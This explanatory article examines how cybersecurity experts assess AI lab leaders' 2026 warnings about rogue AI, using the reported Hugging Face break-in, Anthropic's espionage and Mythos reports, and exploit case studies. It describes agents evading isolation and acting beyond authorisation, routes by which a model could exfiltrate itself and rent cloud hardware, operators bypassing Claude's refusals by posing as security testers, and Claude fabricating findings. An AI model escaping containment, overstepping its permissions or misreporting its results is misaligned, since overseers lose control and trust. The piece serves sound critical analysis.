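# How cybersecurity experts assess AI lab leaders' warnings about rogue AI

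## What the warnings say and what security professionals ask of them

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI systems had begun to act outside their operators' control and could soon do far more damage. Many cybersecurity professionals, including some former senior officials of British and American security agencies, responded that the warnings lacked evidence and did not explain how the harm would happen. Others in the profession share much of the alarm.

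These warnings predate the systems they now concern. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that day that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, along with more than 350 researchers, executives and others. The statement gave no mechanism, date or probability. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticized the motive behind it, arguing that talk of a monster distracted people from the industry's data theft, energy use and bias.

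The warnings of 2026 are longer and more specific, so critics can argue with their content. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. In June Anthropic published a report on AI's role in building its own successors, which the Council on Foreign Relations thought arguably more important than the company's very public dispute with the US government that month. On 12 September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full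 speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the passage.

The critics disagree with one another. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed security specialists who think ordinary controls can contain most of the danger. Security researchers at Cisco Talos call a break-in by OpenAI's agents "a wake-up call". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) criticizes Amodei for asking too little and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible.

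### Agents, swarms, sandboxes and the word "rogue"

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. If someone asks for the cheapest Friday train to Leeds, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent with a web browser and a bank card searches for trains, compares fares, fills in the forms and pays.

A swarm is a group of agents that work at the same time and exchange information. For example, a shopkeeper might have fifty agents check suppliers' prices and post the results in one spreadsheet so that they don't repeat each other's work. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated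 and Behaved* (2026).

A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates whatever runs inside it from everything else. Web browsers use one to stop the code on a news site from opening the photos on the reader's disk. Labs build larger sandboxes to test whether a model can hack. This is awkward because the lab is asking the model to break into things while relying on it not to escape. A single permitted connection, such as one that lets the model download software, can give it a way out.

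The meaning of "rogue" is contested. In its narrow sense, rogue behaviour means actions by an AI system that its operators did not authorise. If an agent told to find a meeting slot deletes a colleague's dentist appointment without authorisation, that is rogue behaviour in this sense, even though the agent was carrying out its assigned task. Many people take the word to imply also that the system has purposes of its own.

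Several security and computing specialists reject the stronger sense. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes that no security engineer would have approved. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the July break-in negligence. Amodei described the agents in the same events as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Both sides accept that the agents did things nobody had asked for, but they disagree about how to fix the problem. Better engineering should be enough if the fault lay in a weak sandbox and a badly chosen reward, but if training produces systems that pursue a goal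 past every boundary, a stronger sandbox will work only until a more capable system escapes it.

Public debate often confuses human misuse of AI with rogue behaviour, which is a separate matter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use its model Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance and other harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had an AI system move a live botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator, to new control servers in six minutes. The operator authorised all the important actions. Such cases are good evidence of what models can do when people direct them, but no evidence that a model would do the same unasked.

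### Four kinds of warning

A reported incident, such as the July break-in, is a claim that something happened to somebody's computers on a particular date. Support for the claim can come from logs, the victim's account, or outsiders with access to both. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an attempt at such an outside review by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

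Other warnings rest on what a model can do in tests. According to the Free Press Journal's summary, Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* pointed to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that the cyber risk was no longer theoretical. To judge such a claim, an outsider needs to know the tasks, the number of attempts and the amount of human help, and to have some idea of whether the targets had working defences. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model would carry out such tasks without instructions.

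Both lab leaders and government agencies have made forecasts with dates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet. An international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, according to Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026), in *Cyber chief*, expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Whatever their flaws, dated forecasts can eventually be tested, provided the forecaster has said what would count as the event.

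A probability of catastrophe is much harder to test. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will barely help distinguish a good forecast of 10% from a good forecast of 0.1%, since both treated survival as the likely outcome. The estimate therefore has to be judged by the reasoning behind it, or by the forecaster's record on smaller questions that have been settled.

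Problems arise when people use evidence for one kind of warning to support another. A real break-in shows that a break-in is possible, but it supports a forecast of something larger only with further premises, which need their own evidence.

### How security professionals support a claim

Security professionals have spent decades evaluating alarming claims, many of them from people with something to sell, and have developed habits for judging them.

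One practice among security professionals is to begin with a threat model, which specifies who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and access, to which target, and with what result. A hospital's threat model might describe a criminal group that uses passwords bought from another criminal to encrypt patient records and demand a ransom. The "who" is hard to specify for rogue AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, conceded to Ortutay that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, and found it easier to picture a human adversary using one to do it. The closest familiar model is probably the insider, an employee with legitimate access who does something nobody approved. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommends limiting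 an AI agent's permissions, monitoring its activity and looking for anomalies, which are much the same controls that companies use on insiders.

Security professionals also ask for an attack path, the chain of steps that must all succeed for an attacker to get from a starting point to the harm. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning" largely because it lacks one. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made the same complaint to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, saying that you can assert endless "science-fiction plots" if you don't have to "show your predicates".

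After an intrusion, defenders look for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a network address the attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organizations can use these traces to check a report. If a company in Texas publishes an address, a bank in Oslo can search its own records for it, and a match helps corroborate the original report. Logs can provide similar evidence within a single case. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs when Anthropic reported a spying campaign run largely by AI in 2025. Trend Micro based its botnet account on more than 200 session logs, which gives it better support, though the company sells security products and did the analysis itself.

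The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier. CVE-2021-44228, for example, refers to one specific flaw in a piece of logging software. When someone claims that an AI model found a serious flaw, people can check the claim once the flaw has an identifier, because the software's maker can confirm the flaw and others can reproduce it.

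After an incident, security teams write a post-mortem that covers the timeline, how the intruder got in, what the intruder touched, what stopped the intrusion and what damage it did. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wants the labs' stranger episodes handled this way. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) argues that a model that breaks out of a sandbox is "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study". Lee also complains that the three experts who briefed US senators on AI danger that September had not spent careers in security, forensics or incident response, although one of them had worked on METR's investigation.

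Intelligence agencies also use a graded vocabulary. American analysts follow a published scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%. They separately report their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the sources. An analyst can therefore call an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Amodei's forecast is a "worry" about what a swarm "could be capable of", and neither phrase corresponds to a probability on the scale. Hubinger does give a numerical estimate, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether it comes from a model, a survey of arguments or a feeling.

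### The arithmetic of an attack path

The hospital again. The crew has to steal a clerk's password, get past the second login check, move from the clerk's computer to the records server, gain an administrator's rights there, and destroy the backups. Give every step a 70% chance, which is generous, and suppose that the steps are independent, so that luck with one has no bearing on the next. The chance of completing all five is

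0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

Security professionals keep asking for the individual steps in a rogue AI scenario because a scenario can seem likely when each step is likely, even if the whole scenario is unlikely. If five independent steps each have a 70% chance of succeeding, all five will succeed only about one time in six.

The same arithmetic badly understates the attacker's chance of success if the attacker gets more than one try. With two attempts at each step, the chance of passing a step rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the chance of finishing rises to about 62%. With three attempts, it is 87%. If ten separate crews each make one run with a 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is about 84%. Adding a second way past the login check, also with a 70% chance of working, helps less, raising the chance of finishing only from 17% to 22%.

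Agents are easy to restart and copy, so these corrections apply fairly strongly to them. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, summed up the argument for parallel runs when he told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous".

Other considerations lower the attacker's odds. Ten copies of one model may all stall at the same step if the model lacks some skill, and ten runs are then hardly better than one. Failed attempts also give defenders a chance to detect the attack. If the attacker can retry forever but each failure has a 50% chance of detection that ends the attack, each step succeeds with probability 0.7 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.82, and the chance that all five succeed is about 38%. Without any detection, unlimited retries would raise that figure to 100%. Martin's objection that Amodei's scenario "assumes no monitoring" therefore concerns the chance of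 detection, the number that affects the result most.

Sceptics can abuse the method as well. If they split the same path into ten steps and keep each at 70%, the overall probability falls to 3%, even though the actual risk is the same. Each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps succeeded, and an attacker who has got through four hard steps is probably good enough for the fifth. In the extreme case, where a single skill determines success at every step, the chance of completing all five is 70%, the same as for any one of them.

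A truly impossible step, by contrast, blocks the path no matter how many times the AI retries or how many copies of it try. Some of the sharpest disagreements about rogue AI are over whether a particular step is impossible.

### Five questions for any warning

The habits of the trade come down to five questions:

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. What did somebody observe, and what did somebody extrapolate?
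3. Which steps lead to the harm?
4. Who outside the lab can check it?
5. What would show it wrong, and by when?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. Johnson reports that Coxon told CBS News people could not "unplug" a frontier model after its deployment because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers on the internet.

Coxon's claim is unclear about whether it concerns today's models or later ones, and whether the "other computers" are household machines or the specialised kind in data centres. OpenAI's agents had been observed that summer reaching the internet and using stolen credentials on another company's servers. The claim depends on a further step, in which a model copies its own files to another computer and starts running there.

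Aguirre told Ortutay roughly how an AI system could spread on its own. It would contact a company that rents out computing power, run itself on that hardware, pay for the service or go unnoticed by whoever does pay, and then spread by hacking more machines or acquiring money such as Bitcoin. But Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "a zero chance" of a model extracting itself and running in the wild, because Anthropic's best models run on what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, agrees that very little hardware in the world could host such systems.

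Tait's reply is strong against Coxon's version, which involves thousands of computers. It is weaker against Aguirre's, in which the model rents space in a data centre, because data centres have the right machines. The doubtful steps in Aguirre's version are getting a very large set of files out of the lab, paying the bill, and going unnoticed by a cloud company that has strong commercial reasons to know its big customers.

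Outsiders could check those things. Evaluators with access to a lab's systems could test the copying step under controlled conditions, and cloud companies could look for customers they cannot identify. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which would help if it covers such tests. On the last question, Thickstun did better than most people on either side by saying that evidence that a model can replicate itself on other systems, even in theory, would change the assessment. Coxon's claim has no date, so the passing of time cannot count against it. Tait's claim of "zero chance" is equally bold, and one confirmed case would disprove it.

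### Dangers without a precedent

Security professionals developed these standards for events that happen often. Defenders have learned from thousands of ransomware attacks what an attack path looks like and roughly how often each step succeeds. Nobody has such figures for an AI system escaping permanently, and human extinction would leave no one to study what happened.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They also say that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged for plausibility. The usual formula for risk, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, helps little with human extinction because almost any probability above zero gives an enormous result. They searched the literature in September 2024, before AI agents started turning up on other people's servers,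 so the review doesn't account for the events of 2026. It also leaves out the blogs and books where much of this debate takes place, but it is a fair assessment of the academic work published by then.

Security professionals also sometimes act before anyone has been harmed. Companies repair flaws that no criminal has yet used because someone has demonstrated them. Sabin mentions researchers at the company Calif who used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread without anyone clicking on anything. Their demonstration was enough to show the danger without a wave of stolen accounts. Security professionals ask for a mechanism, and people warning of an unprecedented danger can often provide part of one. Amodei makes three claims that can be assessed separately: the July swarm did little damage, a swarm with the same faults and greater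 abilities could do a great deal, and abilities are growing fast. Outsiders can test the third claim and some of the second, whatever they think of his conclusion.

Publishing evidence also carries risks, because attackers could follow a complete attack path themselves. Lee, who wants much more evidence from the labs, warns that someone could use a model to develop a countermeasure to a published detection method overnight. The usual solution is to show the sensitive material to a few trusted outsiders. British officials have been pressing for access while issuing their own warnings. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC tells all organisations that frontier models have changed the risks they face. In the Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026), the country's spy chief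 urges developers to open their labs to testing.

### Chronology, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event or document |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology" |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic, "When AI builds itself" |
| June 2026 | Amodei, "Policy on the AI Exponential" |
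| 23 June 2026 | Intelligence alliance's warning on AI cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
| 26 August 2026 | METR's investigation of the break-in |
| Early September 2026 | Pachocki, "An Alien Mind"; Coxon's resignation |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 16 September 2026 | Briefing of US senators on AI danger |
| November 2026 | NCSC's two-year forecast |
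| 30 November 2026 | Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" |
| Early December 2026 | NCSC, "A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response" |
| 5 December 2026 | Associated Press report of the British spy chief's warning |

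## Anthropic's 2025 report of a spying campaign run largely by AI

Ten months before Amodei's forecast about swarms, Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. People directed the campaign, so this was misuse rather than rogue behaviour. But the argument that followed was an early version of the one about rogue AI. Anthropic had made a startling claim about its own model, and security professionals asked for evidence that the company had not published.

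### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. A commentary in SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, which would mean three to five organisations, and noted that such a low rate could reflect either good defences or a weak method. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* described the 30 targets as at least 30 breaches.

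The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as mapping the target's systems, looking for weaknesses, trying out stolen passwords and sorting stolen data, and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. Each job also looked innocent on its own. The tools were mostly open-source programs that legitimate testers also use. A person had to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

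Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The 80 to 90% figure

Anthropic's main claim was that the AI "executed approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". The company inferred this from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. This speed is good evidence that software was driving the model, but weaker evidence of how much the model decided, since a simple script can also send several requests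 a second.

Anthropic never defined a unit of tactical work. It put the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which may not mean the same thing as tactical work, because it presumably includes choosing targets and approving attacks. Anthropic's own examples give different numbers. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time is between 1% and 14%, even though a person alone made the decision to attack.

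The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. He said the campaign still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and estimated that it would have taken about ten people without AI. His estimate is probably a better guide than the percentage to what the attackers gained, though outsiders can't check either number.

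### The missing indicators of compromise

A conventional threat-intelligence report helps other defenders look for the same intruder. Analysts describe whom the intruder attacked and when, how it got in, which programs it used, and why they blame a particular group or country. Many label each technique with a code from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, so that readers can compare the case with earlier ones. An appendix lists the indicators of compromise, often with detection rules that a company can load into its security software.

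Anthropic's 13-page report includes a diagram, an account of the attack in six phases and a general description of the tools, but no network addresses, file fingerprints or detection rules. It also gives no explanation of why Anthropic blamed China.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and that existing products could detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. A consultant who posts as "Kostas T" scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value", The Stack reported. The researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff", according to a copy of a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database. BleepingComputer had asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

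Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was kinder and credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she complained that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the model's output was. She thought defenders could learn more from prompts, code samples and examples of failure.

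The critics' arguments conflict somewhat. If the hackers used ordinary tools that existing products detect, as Beaumont said, a list of indicators would have protected few more organisations. But the list would still have let outsiders confirm that the campaign took place, and perhaps match it to a group that other companies were already tracking.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Anthropic had also notified the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the affected organisations. So some outsiders could check the intrusions, although the public does not know which of them did or what they found.

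Klein also gave CyberScoop some of Anthropic's reasons for blaming China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence that it could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and concluded that they wanted to be seen. Saade's theory is speculative, and Anthropic's report contains little evidence that readers could use to test it.

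Another argument for secrecy is that published details could teach imitators. That is a strong reason to withhold the prompts Easterly wanted, since a story that worked on Claude once might work again, but a poor reason to withhold a network address, which doesn't teach anyone to hack.

### What only the lab could see

The critics were right that no outsider could check the 80 to 90% figure, but a full list of indicators would not have changed that. A victim's records might show a scan, a login and a large download, and these look much the same whether a person, a script or Claude chose the command. The instructions and Claude's responses were in Anthropic's logs, so checking the figure would have required a reviewer with the kind of access METR's investigators later had at OpenAI.

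Anthropic could see only how Claude was used, but it extrapolated to other companies' models, writing that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models".

### The September 2026 reports

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the operating model of the GTG-1002 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. PentAGI, a framework that anyone can download, now reproduces much of the same machinery, which weakens the argument about imitators. The main hacking cases are these:

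| Anthropic's label | Operators | Reported scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Chose each target and refined the workflows |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Data on about 200 organisations taken through one software provider | Set general goals and demanded ransoms |
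| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Roughly 50 organisations targeted | Built tools, reviewed results and joined in some intrusions |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days | Listed the targets |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Built tools and directed the agents |

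This time Anthropic published indicators for several of the cases, including attackers' network addresses and web domains, and named the malware in the Russian one. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described how the Russian group attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, so readers could compare the two companies' accounts. These details answer much of Beaumont's complaint. Easterly's is harder to answer because readers still have to trust Anthropic's logs for claims such as that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and warned that they were not typical, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

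Google's Mandiant unit sees attacks from the victims' side, because it investigates break-ins. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a team of agents there. The agents stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in under six hours. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, they fixed their own technical problems and switched network addresses without help. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the theft to a criminal group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only an attacker suspected of having financial motives.

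Much of the state hacking in Google's September report was more mundane. One Iranian group used AI models, including Google's Gemini, to find email addresses and translate the messages it used to trick people. A group allegedly linked to China asked Gemini to design an automated attack system, but got no further than trying to build it. Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. That is compatible with Anthropic's report from the same month, in which agents ran for hours or days with little supervision but people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

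Google's position changed within ten weeks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compared widely used software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at organisations that had not yet updated. Google's investigators examined the hackers' code, which had comments in Russian, and found victims' data on the hackers' server that pointed to French websites. Google did not name a group or a state. The hackers' code and server are a third source of evidence, besides a lab's logs and a victim's network, and can show what part AI played without the lab's help.

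Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" is best read as referring to the intrusion itself. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reported that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Somebody had also built the system and was supposed to supply it with the keys to an AI service.

Later evidence has therefore supported Anthropic's general claim of 2025. The claim was already plausible then, because researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. A year later, Google, without relying on Anthropic's logs, had found agents doing similar work. None of this evidence confirms the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002.

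Invented results have become less of a problem where software can check the work. The Chinese-speaking group had agents test each attack on a laboratory copy of the target product and keep editing it until it worked, so the tests would soon have exposed a false report of success. The problem persists elsewhere. Fixes for two flaws in the web programming language PHP were released on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

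### Why misuse enters arguments about rogue AI

People directed all these attacks. The GTG-1002 campaign is particularly weak evidence about what Claude would do on its own, because the operators had told Claude it was helping with a defensive test.

News coverage still discusses people's misuse of AI alongside rogue behaviour by AI. Mancini's article moves from the criminals Google described to the break-in at Hugging Face, and WDBO, a Florida radio station, mentioned Coxon's resignation in its story on Anthropic's September report.

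Misuse bears on rogue AI when it shows that an attacker has completed a step that a rogue system would also need. In Aguirre's scenario, a model has to find hardware and someone to pay for it. Google found suspected activity by a Chinese-linked group that ran AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where the companies that monitor commercial models could not see them. In April 2026 another attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful processors at a victim's expense. The ShinyHunters affiliates ran their agents on AI accounts stolen from their victims.

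So attackers have already run AI on other people's hardware and at their expense. But humans set this up, and the Chinese-linked group used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. To do the same on its own, a frontier model would first have to get its files out of the lab, which did not happen in any of these cases. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried to get access to an unreleased Claude model, which is easier than stealing the model itself, but every attempt failed.

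## Claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview as proof that the cyber risk from AI was no longer theoretical. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. A misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic had already leaked a draft of the announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft, in which Anthropic predicted a wave of models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

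### What Anthropic announced and who got the model

A flaw is a mistake in a program, such as a missing check on the length of a message. An exploit is working code that uses the mistake to do something the program should prevent. Many flaws never lead to an exploit because other defences prevent it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it.

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added that the model could also write exploits for such flaws "when directed by a user to do so". They wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the ability came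 from general improvements in programming and reasoning. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before other models caught up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. About 50 organisations had access at first, and on 2 June Anthropic said it would add roughly 150 more. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the country's electronic spying, was testing the model by May, people familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026). But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, got full access only around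 10 June, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports.

Some independent observers approved of the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But withholding a product also makes it sound powerful, so the restriction is not itself evidence of what the model can do.

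Anthropic published a 244-page system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities, tests and known risks. It was the first that Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic also published a technical post, which is probably more useful to security professionals because it names specific flaws.

### Flaws that outsiders can look up

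Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then each took one file, read the code, ran the program to test their suspicions and wrote reports. A final copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention.

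Most of the flaws in the post are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted space. A standard tool detects these errors as they happen, so the model can't easily pass off an invented one as real. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude had claimed to have stolen credentials that it had made up. Carlini and colleagues concede that no equivalent tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in someone without a password.

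The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the sender numbers the bytes and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked whether the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could supply a start about two billion away from any sensible value. That distance overflowed the calculation OpenBSD used to compare positions, so it treated the start as both before the only gap on its list and after everything received so far. OpenBSD deleted that gap, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

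An attacker could use this flaw to crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, but not to take it over. Anthropic searched OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the search also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more dangerous. Its file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a space that held only 96, so an attacker could overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory. Two common defences against this were missing at that point in the code. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for administrator login. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but only 200 would fit at a time, so the model split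 it across six messages. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody helped the model after the initial request.

The FreeBSD flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2026-4747. OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed the flaw in their system, and version 8.1 of the video software FFmpeg fixes three flaws that the model found. Programmers can read the faulty code and the repairs. But the repairs don't show how the model found the flaws or how much help it had, so programmers still depend on Anthropic's account for that.

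According to the post, the model also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It was more successful from inside a machine, where in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user administrator access.

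In another failure, Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit from a flaw it found in virtual machine software. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that is supposed to keep the programs inside it away from the real one. Cloud companies run each customer's programs in one, and an AI model can be sandboxed the same way, so this failure bears directly on rogue AI. The flaw let a program inside the virtual machine write to the memory of the computer outside, and using it to crash that computer would have been easy.

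### How far the counts go

By 7 April maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so outsiders had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic for the claim of "thousands". The best evidence for it came from security contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the remaining reports held up as well, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

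The estimate may be about right, but Anthropic hired the contractors. It also sends the flaws it considers most severe for human review, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This figure also comes through Anthropic, though companies have little reason to exaggerate the faults in their own software.

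A test using known flaws in the Firefox browser best shows the change from earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway in 29 more. But the researchers had left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so attacking a real copy of Firefox would have taken more work. This seems to conflict with a statement elsewhere in the post that all the exploits it discusses worked against fully defended systems.

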